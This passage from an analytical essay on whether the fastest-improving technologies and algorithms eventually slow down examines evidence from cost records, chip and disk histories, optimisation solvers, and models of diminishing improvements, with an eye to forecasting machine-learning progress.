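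It is unclear why fitting the hindcast errors requires a higher θ. Farmer and Lafond point out that θ is hard to estimate from short records and probably differs between technologies. Changes in the underlying rates could also add to the errors. But if the rates kept drifting, errors could grow with the horizon faster than the formula allows, and Farmer and Lafond saw no clear sign of this.

Accounting for the correlation reduced forecast errors by only a few percent, even one year ahead. The correlation is not evidence that a burst of rapid improvement will continue for another five or ten years.

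### A possible shortfall after 11 years

In the hindcasts, actual progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast, which is the one hint there that improvement slows down. For horizons up to 11 years, Farmer and Lafond could not reject the hypothesis that forecasts were right on average. Beyond 11 years they found some evidence of bias, but they caution that far fewer data and technologies are available.

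This evidence is thin. Only 20 technologies have records long enough for a forecast more than 11 years ahead, and they supply about 1,500 such hindcasts. About a third of these are for milk. Milk, primary aluminium and primary magnesium together account for more than half, and all three improve at 0.04 a year or less. Laser diodes and DNA sequencing, two of the five very fast technologies, supply no hindcasts more than seven years ahead. The authors found that giving each technology equal weight left their results on forecast errors qualitatively unchanged, but they did not test the late shortfall separately for fast and slow technologies.

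The shortfall could also be larger than it looks because of how the 53 technologies were chosen. Each had to show significant improvement over its whole record, including the years later used to test the hindcasts. A technology that improved for a decade and then became more expensive again would have been more likely to fail this test and be excluded. The sample is therefore somewhat biased toward technologies that kept improving.

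### Fast improvement and fast production growth

A slowdown at long horizons would make sense if improvement depends on production and production growth eventually slows. Nagy and colleagues provide some weak evidence for this. They tested six formulas on their 62 technologies, including Moore's law and Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production. They again made hindcasts, but fitted each formula to all the data before the starting year. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's law fell further behind at longer horizons, although the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

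Forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast, and all of them improve slowly if at all.

Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law an even greater advantage in their hindcasts for 51 technologies by using actual future production, which a real forecaster would not have known. It still predicted only slightly better than Moore's law, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law overestimated progress, the other usually did too.

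Their table of production growth is more informative about very fast improvement. The four fastest-improving technologies in it are hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. Cumulative production of these four also grew fastest, at logarithmic rates between 0.58 and 0.82 a year, while none of the other 47 exceeded 0.42. The table omits DNA sequencing because the authors had no production data for it.

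Cumulative production of transistors grew by 79% a year, and their cost fell by about 45% with each doubling of that total. In logarithmic terms, production grew at 0.58 a year, and the exponent relating cost to production was 0.85. Multiplying the two gives an improvement rate of 0.49 a year, close to the directly measured 0.50. If production growth drives the improvement and slowed to 0.10 a year, the improvement rate would fall to 0.085, and performance would double every eight years instead of every 17 months.

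Rapid production growth does not by itself make costs fall quickly. Cumulative production of wind turbines grew at a rate of 0.36 a year, while their cost fell at only 0.04. Farmer and Lafond remark that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend. If so, a cost trend that has been steady for decades could still break if it depends on rapid production growth.

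### Computing sped up over the long run

Most of Farmer and Lafond's 53 records contain fewer than 20 years of data. Over more than a century, improvement in information technology has sped up. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the data points that improved on all earlier ones. In all six cases they could reject a constant rate of improvement, and doubling times had become shorter.

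They fitted a family of curves in which the rate of improvement can depend on the level of performance, y:

rate = β·y^(−λ).

If λ is zero, the rate is constant and progress is exponential. If λ is positive, progress slows as performance improves, and if it is negative, progress speeds up. All six estimates were negative. A λ of −0.1, for example, would mean that every tenfold improvement in performance raised the rate by 26%.

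This curve can't hold forever, because with a negative λ it reaches infinite performance at a finite date. The authors considered the implied dates too uncertain to be meaningful, and they could not show that this was the right curve. Two exponential trends, a slower one followed by a faster one, fitted about as well, and a trend that has already changed once could change again. The authors also warn that a good fit to past data may not predict the future.

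Each of the six records covers a succession of technologies. The record for computation starts with mechanical calculators and continues through vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The record for storage runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. Farmer and Lafond's records mostly follow a single product. A field can therefore speed up even if every product in it improves at a constant or declining rate, because faster-improving products keep replacing slower ones.

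This weakens the advice to use the longest record available. Farmer and Lafond tested that advice with windows of up to 35 years, and they accept that constant exponential improvement may only be a good approximation over 50 years or less. Someone who averaged a century of accelerating progress in computing would have underestimated the progress that followed. When a field switches between methods, it is hard to say whether the relevant long-run trend is that of the current method or of the whole field.

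Still, all six measures come from information technology, which is famous for rapid progress, so they are a poor basis for expecting acceleration elsewhere.

### How rare fast rates are

Singh and colleagues give the broadest picture of how rates vary, with estimates for 1,757 technology domains. More than 60% of the domains have estimated rates below 0.125, or a doubling time of more than five and a half years. Only 201, about 11%, are above 0.365, the estimate for integrated circuits. The share of very fast technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample is roughly similar, at five of 66, or about 8%.

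The fast domains are concentrated in computing and communications, where 106 of the 174 domains (61%) have rates above 0.365, compared with about 6% of domains elsewhere. The 20 fastest domains all involve software, and their rates range from 1.42 to 2.29. A rate of 1.1 is extraordinary for technology in general, but many software domains have similar rates.

More domains have very high rates than the authors' summary suggests. The skewed curve they fitted, a lognormal, implies that about five of the 1,757 domains should have rates of 1.42 or more, but their list contains 20. A forecaster who relied on the curve would therefore be too quick to dismiss a very high estimate as a fluke.

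But the estimates themselves are predictions from patents, not measurements. For each patent, Singh and colleagues calculated how often it lies on the paths of citations that connect other patents, and scaled the result to between 0 and 1. They then averaged this centrality over all the patents in a domain. The equation they fitted to the 30 technologies with measured rates is

ln(rate) ≈ 6.22 × (average centrality) − 4.97,

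with a small correction when converting back from logarithms. Because the equation is exponential, small differences in centrality matter a great deal: an increase of 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.9. In earlier work, a close variant of the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rates. This is a strong relationship, but it leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

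The problem is worst in software, where the estimates are highest. Singh and colleagues say that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods, so there is little to check those estimates against. The method also uses patents from 1976 to 2015 to assign each domain a single constant rate, so it can indicate how unusual a rate of 1.1 is, but not how long such a rate lasts.

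### Too few very fast cases

None of these studies reports a direct test of whether the fastest technologies slow down more than the rest. Such a test would require picking out the fastest technologies in one period, measuring how far their rates fell in the next, and comparing that fall with what noise and selection alone would produce.

The available cost records would support only a weak test. Farmer and Lafond's five very fast technologies supply about 1,040 of the 6,391 hindcasts, and about 85% of those 1,040 are for transistors and memory chips. These two are hardly independent, since memory chips are made of transistors and both benefited from the same advances in chip manufacturing. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors grew in much the same way when they removed a random half of the technologies, but a random half still consists mostly of slow technologies, so the check has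 little bearing on the fast ones.

The wider sample is also unrepresentative. Researchers collected the records mainly because they were available, and Lafond and colleagues warn of strong sample bias. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of their 53 improving technologies as chemicals, including metals such as aluminium. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Those records end before the oil shocks of the 1970s, so they cannot show whether the rapid cost reductions of the post-war decades continued after them.

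Applying the results to machine learning also means going outside the range of the data. Even DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies, improved by less than 3x a year, near the low end of current estimates of how fast AI training efficiency is improving.

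## What happened to the technologies and algorithms that improved fastest

Individual histories are more informative about very fast technologies than the pooled cost records. Improvement eventually slowed in most of the famous cases, but in some it slowed on only one measure. Memory chips and hard disks had also slowed and recovered once before their latest slowdown.

All rates in the table are logarithmic, and a falling price counts as improvement. Solvers are programs that find the best plan that satisfies a list of constraints.

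| Case | Before | Fastest period | After | Kind of reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor prices, adjusted for quality | 0.36 (1988–94) | 1.00 (1994–2001) | 0.52 (2001–04), then disputed: 0.04 or 0.54 (about 2009–14) | Partly back to its earlier rate, then unclear |
| Microprocessor performance | – | 0.47 (1990–2000) | 0.34 (2000–04), 0.25 (2004–13) | Rate roughly halved, gains kept |
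| Memory-chip prices | 0.19 (1990–95) | 0.62 (1995–99) | 0.34 (1999–2005), 0.48 (2005–11), about 0 (2011–16) | Repeated swings, then below its own average |
| Hard-disk density | 0.22 (early 1970s to early 1990s) | 0.47 (from the early 1990s) | 0.26 (2005–14), 0.08 recently | Below its own average, gains kept |
| Flash-memory density | – | 0.29 | – | None seen |
| DNA sequencing cost | – | 0.84 (13-year average) | – | Record too short to tell |
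| Solar module cost | – | 0.14 (1956–2013 average) | – | Price rose above its trend line, then returned |
| Linear programming solvers | – | 0.49 (1987–2001) | 0.12 (2001–20) | Slowdown, gains kept |
| Integer programming solvers | – | 0.50 (1997–2002) | 0.16 (2002–12) | Slowdown, size uncertain |
| Chess programs | – | About 50 rating points a year since the 1960s | – | None over four decades |

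### Microprocessors

Microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, have improved mainly because their transistors have shrunk. Flamm (2021) explains in *Measuring Moore's Law* that each new generation of manufacturing technology cut the smallest feature on a chip by about 30%, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5). Processing a given area of silicon became only slightly more expensive over the long run, so the cost of a transistor roughly halved too. New generations arrived every three years until the mid-1990s, which implies that the cost fell by 21% a year, and every two years after that, which implies almost 30%. Intel kept to the two-year schedule until 2014 and then needed about five years for its next generation.

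Prices moved much more erratically. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) found that the price of a microprocessor of constant quality fell by 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, 63% a year from 1994 to 2001, and 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. Statistical tests placed the turning points in the second quarter of 1994 and the last quarter of 2001.

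This apparent burst of progress and partial return to the old rate partly reflects changes in Intel's markup over cost. They separated the change in price into changes in the markup, cost per transistor, and quality other than the number of transistors. Cost per transistor fell by 32% a year before the burst, 35% during it and 25% after it, so it barely sped up during the burst. Most of the burst came from other improvements in quality, and some came from a shrinking markup. After 2001 the markup grew by 11% a year, which accounts for most of the slowdown in price declines.

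Cost per transistor fell more slowly after 2001 in this calculation. However, Intel's figures for its most advanced chips, which exclude research and other non-production costs, show a steady decline of about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. Aizcorbe and her co-authors concluded that the technology itself had not slowed in 2001. The two-year schedule continued for more than a decade after that.

However, the performance users got from new chips began to improve more slowly. Until about 2004, smaller transistors let chips run at a higher clock speed, which is the number of basic steps a processor takes per second. Clock speeds then stalled because faster chips produced too much heat, and manufacturers started putting several processors, or cores, on one chip instead. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, report that scores on standard test programs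 rose by 60% a year from 1990 to 2000, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004, and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013.

After clock speeds stopped rising in 2004, performance kept improving, at about half the rate of the 1990s in logarithmic terms. The 29% figure applies only to users who can keep several cores busy, and the slowdown was greater for those who cannot. Flamm found that the yearly gain for a single program doing integer arithmetic fell from 58% in the late 1990s to 17% between 2005 and 2016.

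### A dispute about chip prices after 2004

It is hard to say how fast microprocessor prices have fallen since then. In the official US producer price index, they fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s but by only 3% a year between late 2011 and early 2015.

Byrne and his co-authors think this slowdown is mostly a measurement error. They object to the usual method, which tracks the price of each chip model over time. Intel lowered the list price within a year for every model it introduced in 2000 and 2001, but for only about 20% of those introduced after 2009. Suppose a chip stays at $200 while a new one with twice the performance goes on sale at the same price. The cost of computing has halved, but an index that follows each model separately shows no change.

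They instead estimated how price depends on performance, using only prices from the first year after each model was introduced. By this estimate, prices fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013.

Flamm disagrees. He also adjusted for quality, but he used many technical features, such as clock speed, memory size and number of cores, and found that prices fell just 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He argues that performance alone is too crude a measure of quality, because other features also affect what a chip costs to make and what buyers will pay for it. He cites a study by Sawyer and So that reproduced the steep decline but found a much smaller one after adding such features. Intel also sells most of its chips after their first year on the market, so using first-year prices gives a lot of weight to models that few people have bought yet. Byrne and his co-authors reply that an index based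 on technical features misses performance gains that no longer come from clock speed.

We can do a rough check without either method. Byrne and his co-authors found that the average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, with no slowdown toward the end. If performance rose by 29% a year, the price per unit of performance fell by about 31% a year (0.89 / 1.29 = 0.69). That is hard to reconcile with a decline of 3.5%. But this estimate uses list prices and ignores how many of each chip Intel sold, so it doesn't settle the question.

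Intel's own cost data have not settled the question either. In 2012, Intel told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by about 30% a year in the early 2000s but by only about 18% a year more recently. In 2015 it presented a revised history that showed a slight acceleration instead, with early declines of 12% to 18% a year and a most recent decline of 19%. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from measuring the density of transistors on real chips to using a theoretical measure. He calculates that even if Intel's forecast for the following generation was right, that generation's late arrival reduced the yearly fall in cost to 9.7%.

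### Memory chips slowed, recovered and slowed again

DRAM chips, which hold a computer's working memory, are a good test because they are a standard commodity with a long price history. In Flamm's figures, prices fell by 46% a year from 1974 to 1980 and 43% a year from 1980 to 1985. The decline then slowed to 25% a year in the late 1980s and 17% a year in the early 1990s.

Memory prices fell more slowly in the decade before 1995, but over the next five years they again fell by 46% a year. A forecaster in 1995 could reasonably have concluded from the slowdown that memory was maturing. But the slowdown was partly in price and not in the technology, because the United States, Europe and the Asian producers were in trade disputes during that decade, which Flamm says had a significant effect on world prices.

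Costs show reversion more clearly. Aizcorbe and her co-authors estimated that cost per transistor at Micron, the largest American maker of DRAM, fell by 25% a year from 1990 to 1995, 45% a year from 1995 to 2001, and 25% a year again from 2001 to 2004. Micron kept the gains from the fast years, but its costs went back to falling at the earlier rate. The underlying technology probably didn't slow in 2001, because new generations were still arriving every two years. The authors point instead to the scale of production and the mix of products.

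The rate kept changing after it reverted to 25%. Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose slightly over the next five years. By then some manufacturers were also blaming limits on how far components could shrink, so this later slowdown is more likely to reflect the technology.

Flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, does not fit the pattern. In *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn of IBM report that the density of flash memory was growing by 33% a year and that of magnetic tape by 25% a year, with no sign of slowing in either. Flash makers eventually switched from shrinking the cells to stacking them in layers, so density kept rising after further shrinking was no longer practical.

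According to the Korean export index, the price of flash fell by 27% a year from 2005 to 2011 but by only 13% a year from 2011 to 2016. A forecaster who watched only density could have missed this slowdown. In microprocessors, by contrast, a stall in clock speed made the slowdown in performance look larger than it was.

### Hard disks and Kryder's law

Engineers usually measure progress in hard disks by areal density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk. According to StorageNewsletter, density first grew by 50% a year, then by only about 25% a year for two decades as the technology matured. A new kind of read head (the part that senses the magnetic bits) and other changes then raised growth to 60% a year. Judging by the densities StorageNewsletter gives, the slow phase lasted from about the early 1970s to the early 1990s.

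Disks became famous for their fast phase of improvement. A 2005 article in *Scientific American* named a law after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. According to The Register (2014), the law said that density more than doubles every two years, and the article cited a 50-million-fold increase since 1956. That increase is 25.6 doublings, or one every 1.9 years between 1956 and 2005. This is slower than Moore's law, which the article described as a doubling every 18 months, although The Register calls it fantastically faster.

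Disk density doubled in less than 18 months only during the fast phase, if at all, since growth of 60% a year is a doubling every 18 months. Kryder's law was an extrapolation of the most recent growth rate, and it failed soon afterwards. Density was about 100 billion bits per square inch in 2005 and reached 1 trillion in commercial drives in April 2014. It therefore grew tenfold in about nine years, or 29% a year, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it more than 20-fold. Growth has since slowed to about 8% a year.

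This was a slowdown in performance itself, and it affects cost directly. According to Fontana and colleagues, if a disk's cost per square inch stays the same and its density grows by a fraction α each year, the cost per bit falls by α / (1 + α) a year. Density growth of 60% therefore cuts the cost per bit by 37.5% a year, and growth of 8% cuts it by 7.4%.

The long-run average would have been a poor predictor of the eventual rate. Growth averaged 41% a year from 1956 to 2014, according to StorageNewsletter. A forecaster who expected the 60% rate to fall back to that average would have been right that growth would slow, but would still have predicted much faster progress than has occurred lately. In 1990, the same forecaster would have been right to expect faster growth than the 25% rate of the previous two decades.

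### DNA sequencing and solar modules

DNA sequencing, the fastest of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, improved very unevenly. Years within one standard deviation of the average would range from almost no improvement to a 5.3-fold improvement, so the average is a poor guide to a typical year. The 13-year record is strong evidence that a technology can improve by orders of magnitude in about a decade, but it is too short to establish sequencing's long-run rate and is only weak evidence of how long such rapid improvement can last.

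Solar modules improved much more slowly but for far longer. Expensive materials pushed up their prices in the 2000s, so progress looks slow if measured only over that period and fast if measured from the price peak. Neither the slowdown nor the burst had much to do with how fast manufacturers were learning to make better panels.

At its peak rate of 0.47, disk density would take less than 17 years to improve as much as solar modules did in 57. A moderate rate can produce as much total improvement as a very fast but short-lived one if it continues for much longer.

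### Linear programming solvers

Algorithms are a closer comparison for machine learning than disks or solar panels, because a better algorithm requires no new factory. Optimisation software has some of the best records of algorithmic progress. A linear program is a problem of choosing the best values for many quantities under constraints, such as how much of each product a factory should make with limited labour and materials. Companies have paid for faster solvers for decades, and researchers can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better hardware by running old and new versions on the same computer.

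Mathematical programming solvers improved very quickly in the 1990s. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies, including one covering 1987 to 2001 in which Bixby attributed a speedup of about 1,000x to algorithms and another 1,000x to hardware. Together, these cut a year's computation to about 30 seconds. In a 2017 presentation, the solver company Gurobi gave the example of a production-planning model with about 1.6 million variables. One solver took an hour and a half to solve it in 1997, and a later version took 59 seconds in 2003, a 91-fold speedup.

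To measure progress over the next two decades, Koch and colleagues tested three solvers from around 2001 against their modern counterparts, comparing the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem. Linear programming algorithms had become about nine times faster and hardware about 20 times faster, for a combined gain of about 180x.

The logarithmic rate of algorithmic improvement fell from about 0.49 to about 0.12. Gurobi also reported in its slides that linear programming algorithms had improved little since 2004. Practitioners had come to consider linear programming solved, but Gurobi noted that it was still the bottleneck in about 2% of the harder integer problems and that more research was needed.

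The slowdown may have begun before 2001. Between 1997 and 2001, the average speedup on a set of 677 problems was only 2.3x, a rate of 0.21. But for models with more than 500,000 rows, it was over 20x, a rate of 0.75, so solvers were still improving rapidly on hard problems.

This difference between easy and hard problems continued into the next two decades. In 2008, researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables that no solver at the time could handle. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days. Koch and colleagues report that modern software on a larger machine needs 16.5 hours, a 200-fold gain in about ten years, part of it from hardware. An average speedup over ordinary problems barely reflects the new ability to solve problems like this one.

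Linear programming might also speed up again. In 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, the chips used to train most neural networks. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), solvers are making increasingly effective use of them. It is too early to tell whether this will have the effect that new read heads had on hard disks.

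### Integer programming solvers

An integer program is a linear program in which some quantities must be whole numbers. A company can't open 0.4 of a warehouse, for example, and rounding a fractional answer may give a bad plan or an impossible one. The solver has to search through many combinations, which makes these problems much harder than ordinary linear programs and leaves more room for clever methods.

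The published speedups vary enormously:

- *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a gain of 780,000x from better algorithms alone between 1991 and 2015.
- A study by Lodi compared a 1991 version of the solver CPLEX directly with the 2007 version and found an average gain of 67.9x.
- Koch and colleagues found an average algorithmic gain of about 50x between 2001 and 2020.
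- Mittelmann, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, puts the total historical speedup at a trillion.

The first two estimates overlap for 16 years but differ. If the 780,000x gain had accumulated at a constant rate, solvers would have gained about 8,500x by 2007, 125 times as much as Lodi measured.

Time limits probably explain part of this gap. Lodi allowed each solver 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, and the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems in that time. Researchers customarily count an unfinished run as if it had finished at the limit. If the old solver would have needed ten days for a problem that the new one solves in 100 seconds, the true speedup is 8,640x, but the measured speedup is 300x. The harder the problem, the more the test understates the gain. Koch and colleagues point out that researchers can make the speedup almost as large as they like by extending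 the limit and including more problems that the old solver can't finish.

Comparing similar tests is a safer way to find out whether progress slowed. CPLEX became about 12 times faster on average from 1997 to 2002 and 4.7 times faster from 2002 to 2012, so the rate of improvement fell from about 0.50 to 0.16. On the hardest problems, the speedups were much larger, at 528x in the first period and up to 79x in the second. But the rate there also fell by roughly two thirds, from about 1.25 to 0.44. The studies used different problems and time limits, so the comparison isn't precise, but it is hard to attribute the whole decline to easy problems that had no room left to improve.

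Hernandez and Brown describe a more encouraging case, in which solvers improved steadily and faster than Moore's law for 21 years. They knew of no related field with greater measured algorithmic progress over such a period. But they note that Gurobi's chief executive, who had an incentive to show large gains, designed the benchmark and did the analysis. Averaging over many problems of different difficulty also makes progress look smoother than it is on any one problem.

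Progress on individual problems is uneven. Koch and colleagues ran a sample of nine problems on both old and new systems, and the combined speedup from software and hardware ranged from 33x to 43,725x. They describe a typical life cycle in which a problem is unsolvable at first and then becomes solvable, almost always because of a better algorithm. Software and hardware both bring steady gains until people consider the problem easy. After that, further speedup comes mostly from hardware.

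Algorithmic progress measured on a fixed set of problems will therefore appear to slow as more of them become easy, even if researchers are solving new problems as fast as ever. It could appear steady forever if researchers keep updating the set with harder problems. The collection that Koch and colleagues used included 149 problems that at least one modern solver could finish in 24 hours but none of the old solvers could. They left these out of their average speedup, which is why they say it considerably underestimates progress.

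Even so, the average is the relevant figure for someone with an ordinary problem. A gain of 50x in 19 years is a rate of about 0.21, somewhat faster than the 0.16 found for hardware. The best solvers are still improving on typical problems, but more slowly than in the 1990s.

### Six fields of algorithms

Grace wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper covers Boolean satisfiability (SAT) logic puzzles, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. Better algorithms typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth over periods of years. Grace describes the paper as a collection of first glances.

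Measured progress in satisfiability (SAT) solvers depends heavily on the choice of test. A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values of variables that make a logical formula true. Solvers compete in regular contests on identical hardware. In Grace's data from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests, which cover 190,074 runs on 3,015 problems, performance improved by only 5% to 15% a year, a doubling every 5 to 14 years. Surveys that researchers compiled afterwards, with problems chosen in hindsight, showed much faster progress.

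A later experiment is consistent with the upper end of that range. Ho and colleagues describe a test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who ran 2019 solvers on a computer from 1999 and solvers from the early 2000s on a modern one. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems. If hardware became about 20 times faster over those 20 years, as Koch and colleagues found for optimisation, the solvers improved by a similar factor, or about 16% a year.

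Chess is the best example of a steady rate. Programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, about half of that from hardware. (Elo is a rating system in which a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%.) Progress had been smooth since the 1960s, except in the last five years of the data. Go programs gained about one stone, the standard unit of handicap, a year for three decades. In factoring, the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but computing power grew 10,000-fold in that time, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from algorithms.

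Comparing these rates with one another, or calling any of them constant, is risky because the result depends on the measure used. Grace points out that progress that slows by one measure always speeds up by another. For example, as a chess program's speed doubles repeatedly, its rating rises in a straight line, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, and the number of moves it looks ahead grows only logarithmically.

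Early machine learning is the most striking example. Grace found that gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk steeply over the previous decades, though recent progress was faster on some vision tasks. She warned, as Hernandez and Brown later did, that percentage points can understate progress at high accuracy. Her report came out a year after AlexNet, and treating the falling percentage gains as a sign that the field was maturing would have led to badly wrong forecasts for the next decade.

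### How these cases came to be famous

The table makes reversion look more certain than it is, because it is built around each technology's fastest period. A better test compares the rate after the peak with the rate before it, since random variation should leave these about equal on average. Disk density grew at 0.22 before its fast phase and has recently grown at about 0.08. Memory prices fell at 0.19 just before their late-1990s burst but had almost stopped falling by 2016. These two cases suggest a real slowdown and not just a return from an unusually good decade. For microprocessor prices, the test has opposite results depending on whether Flamm is right or Byrne and his co-authors are. The test can't be applied to solvers, because their records begin with the fast period.

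But two cases are not many, and people chose them already knowing how they had turned out. Economists studied chip prices closely after 2010 because the official index suggested that Moore's law was ending, and Kryder's law is a popular cautionary tale because it failed. Magnetic tape, whose density kept growing by 25% a year, has received far less attention. The chip cases are also not independent of one another.

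Other biases can make typical progress look faster than it is. Grace notes that the best-known algorithms may be those that improved unusually fast, and that authors who want to promote a field tend to choose its most impressive examples. She noticed integer programming partly because of its large speedups. She recommends contests over retrospective studies, and problems chosen early over those chosen after progress had occurred. By this standard, the SAT contests are better evidence than the 780,000x speedup for integer programming, and they show a far more ordinary rate of improvement.

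Benchmarks can overstate or understate progress. Koch and colleagues explain that a problem usually enters a public collection because it was difficult at first, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Solver companies then tune their software to the collection, so newer versions may look better than they would on unfamiliar problems. But people rarely write down models that no current solver can handle, so the collections leave out some of the problems on which future progress will be greatest. Even in this very successful field, five problems from a collection published in 2003 were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues wrote, despite substantial effort.

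## Why fast improvement slows, and what can sustain it

Microprocessor clock speeds stalled around 2004 because faster chips produced too much heat. A few years earlier, the decline in chip prices had slowed, mainly because Intel's markup was growing. Time alone does not remove a heat limit, but a slowdown caused by a growing markup is temporary because a markup cannot grow forever. Knowing why a technology slowed therefore makes it much easier to predict what comes next. At least five mechanisms can slow fast improvement, and several may operate at once.

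### Limits

Some algorithms face mathematical limits as firm as the rule that no coal plant can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into electricity. Suppose a program sorts a million names by comparing them two at a time. The number of possible orders is a million factorial (1,000,000 × 999,999 × 999,998 and so on). Each comparison has two outcomes, so at best it halves the number of orders still possible. Any such program therefore needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons on average. Comparing every pair of names takes about 500 billion, so that method could be improved by a factor of at most about 27,000. Merge sort, which John von Neumann invented in 1945, comes within 3% of the limit.

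Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an analysis of many families of algorithms. Nearly half of the families barely improved over several decades, even on very large problems. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. Some of the families that barely improved may have been held back by limits, and some by a lack of interest.

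When a limit causes a slowdown, extra research stops helping. Tripling the research budget for merge sort, for example, could save at most 3% of the comparisons. It is much harder to tell whether machine learning is near such a limit, because nobody knows how little computation a given capability requires. Eth and Davidson call the distance to the limits of AI software tremendously uncertain.

### Easy improvements come first

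People usually try easy, obvious ideas before difficult ones. Scott Alexander gives an example from chemistry on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In the seventeenth century, one man discovered phosphorus by examining his own urine. To discover element 117, an international team had to make a rare isotope in Tennessee, ship it to Russia, and bombard it with another rare isotope to produce atoms that lasted a few milliseconds.

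Economists often model technological progress as a random search. Each attempt is a draw from some distribution, and progress occurs only when a draw beats the best so far. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, explain why records get harder to beat. If the current record is in the top 10% of possible attempts, it takes ten tries on average to beat it. The new record will be around the top 5%, so beating it will take about 20. A thousand attempts produce about seven records, and a million only about 14. If people make the same number of attempts each year, the wait for each new record should therefore grow exponentially.

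Erdil and Sevilla compared this prediction with the best scores on machine-learning benchmarks and with world records in speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as quickly as possible. It failed badly in both cases, because new records arrived at roughly constant intervals, or at intervals that lengthened only slowly. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that the model could still hold if the number of attempts grows exponentially too. This could happen because researchers combine known ingredients, and n ingredients have 2^n possible combinations. But Erdil and Sevilla point out that a modeller who can freely choose both the distribution and the number of attempts can fit any series of records.

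What did shrink was the size of each improvement. They modeled the size of the nth improvement as proportional to n^(−b), a pattern known as a power law. In 25 speedrunning categories, b averaged about 0.93 over the first 50 records, so the tenth improvement was typically about 12% as large as the first. In 254 machine-learning benchmarks, b was about 0.57, and the tenth improvement would be about 27% as large as the first. (For the benchmarks, they measured improvement in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones.)

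If b is greater than 1, all future improvements add up to a finite total, and the record approaches a floor above zero. If b is 1 or less, improvements still shrink, but their total has no bound. The speedrunning estimate is too close to 1 to tell which case applies. The machine learning estimate is well below 1, which Erdil and Sevilla take as a sign that the benchmarks were far from their limits.

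This conclusion is fragile. It assumes a power law, but a model in which each improvement is a fixed percentage smaller than the last predicted the benchmarks almost as well, with an average error of 17.3% compared with 16.9%. That model always implies a floor. Estimates from short series can also be misleading. The estimate of b from the first ten records in each speedrunning category was 1.30, which implies a floor, but it fell to 0.93 with 50 records. No machine-learning benchmark had more than 14 results. The benchmark data also end in November 2021 and measure accuracy, not efficiency, so they include the effect of larger training runs.

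Unlike a limit, this mechanism lets extra effort produce extra progress. With steady effort, the rate of improvement falls toward zero, but the technology never stops improving. If b is 0.57 and records arrive at regular intervals, quadrupling the number of records multiplies total improvement by about 1.8.

### The slowest component comes to dominate

Improvement in a total can slow even if improvement in each of its parts does not. Suppose 90% of a product's cost halves every year, while the other 10% falls by 2% a year.

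| Year | Fast part | Slow part | Total cost | Fall in total that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 45.0 | 9.8 | 54.8 | 45% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 9.6 | 32.1 | 41% |
| 3 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 20.7 | 36% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 28% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 20% |
| 6 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 3% |

The total improves at the average of its parts' rates, weighted by each part's share of the remaining cost. The slow part's share grows from 10% at the start to 86% by the end of the sixth year, so the total's rate of improvement eventually falls toward 2% a year, the rate of its slowest part. Computer scientists call a version of this Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up 90% of a program's running time can never make the whole program more than ten times faster.

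Both parts of the cost are improving exactly as before, though someone who saw only the total might conclude that the technology was maturing. Someone with a cost breakdown could have predicted the slowdown in year 0. That prediction could still be too pessimistic, because engineers have more reason to improve or eliminate the slower-improving part once it makes up most of the cost.

This mechanism applies only to parts that are added together, not to gains that multiply. In linear programming, for example, the speedups from better algorithms and better hardware multiplied, so if either the algorithms or the hardware had stopped improving, the other would have continued to speed up the solvers at its own rate.

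### One-off corrections of past waste

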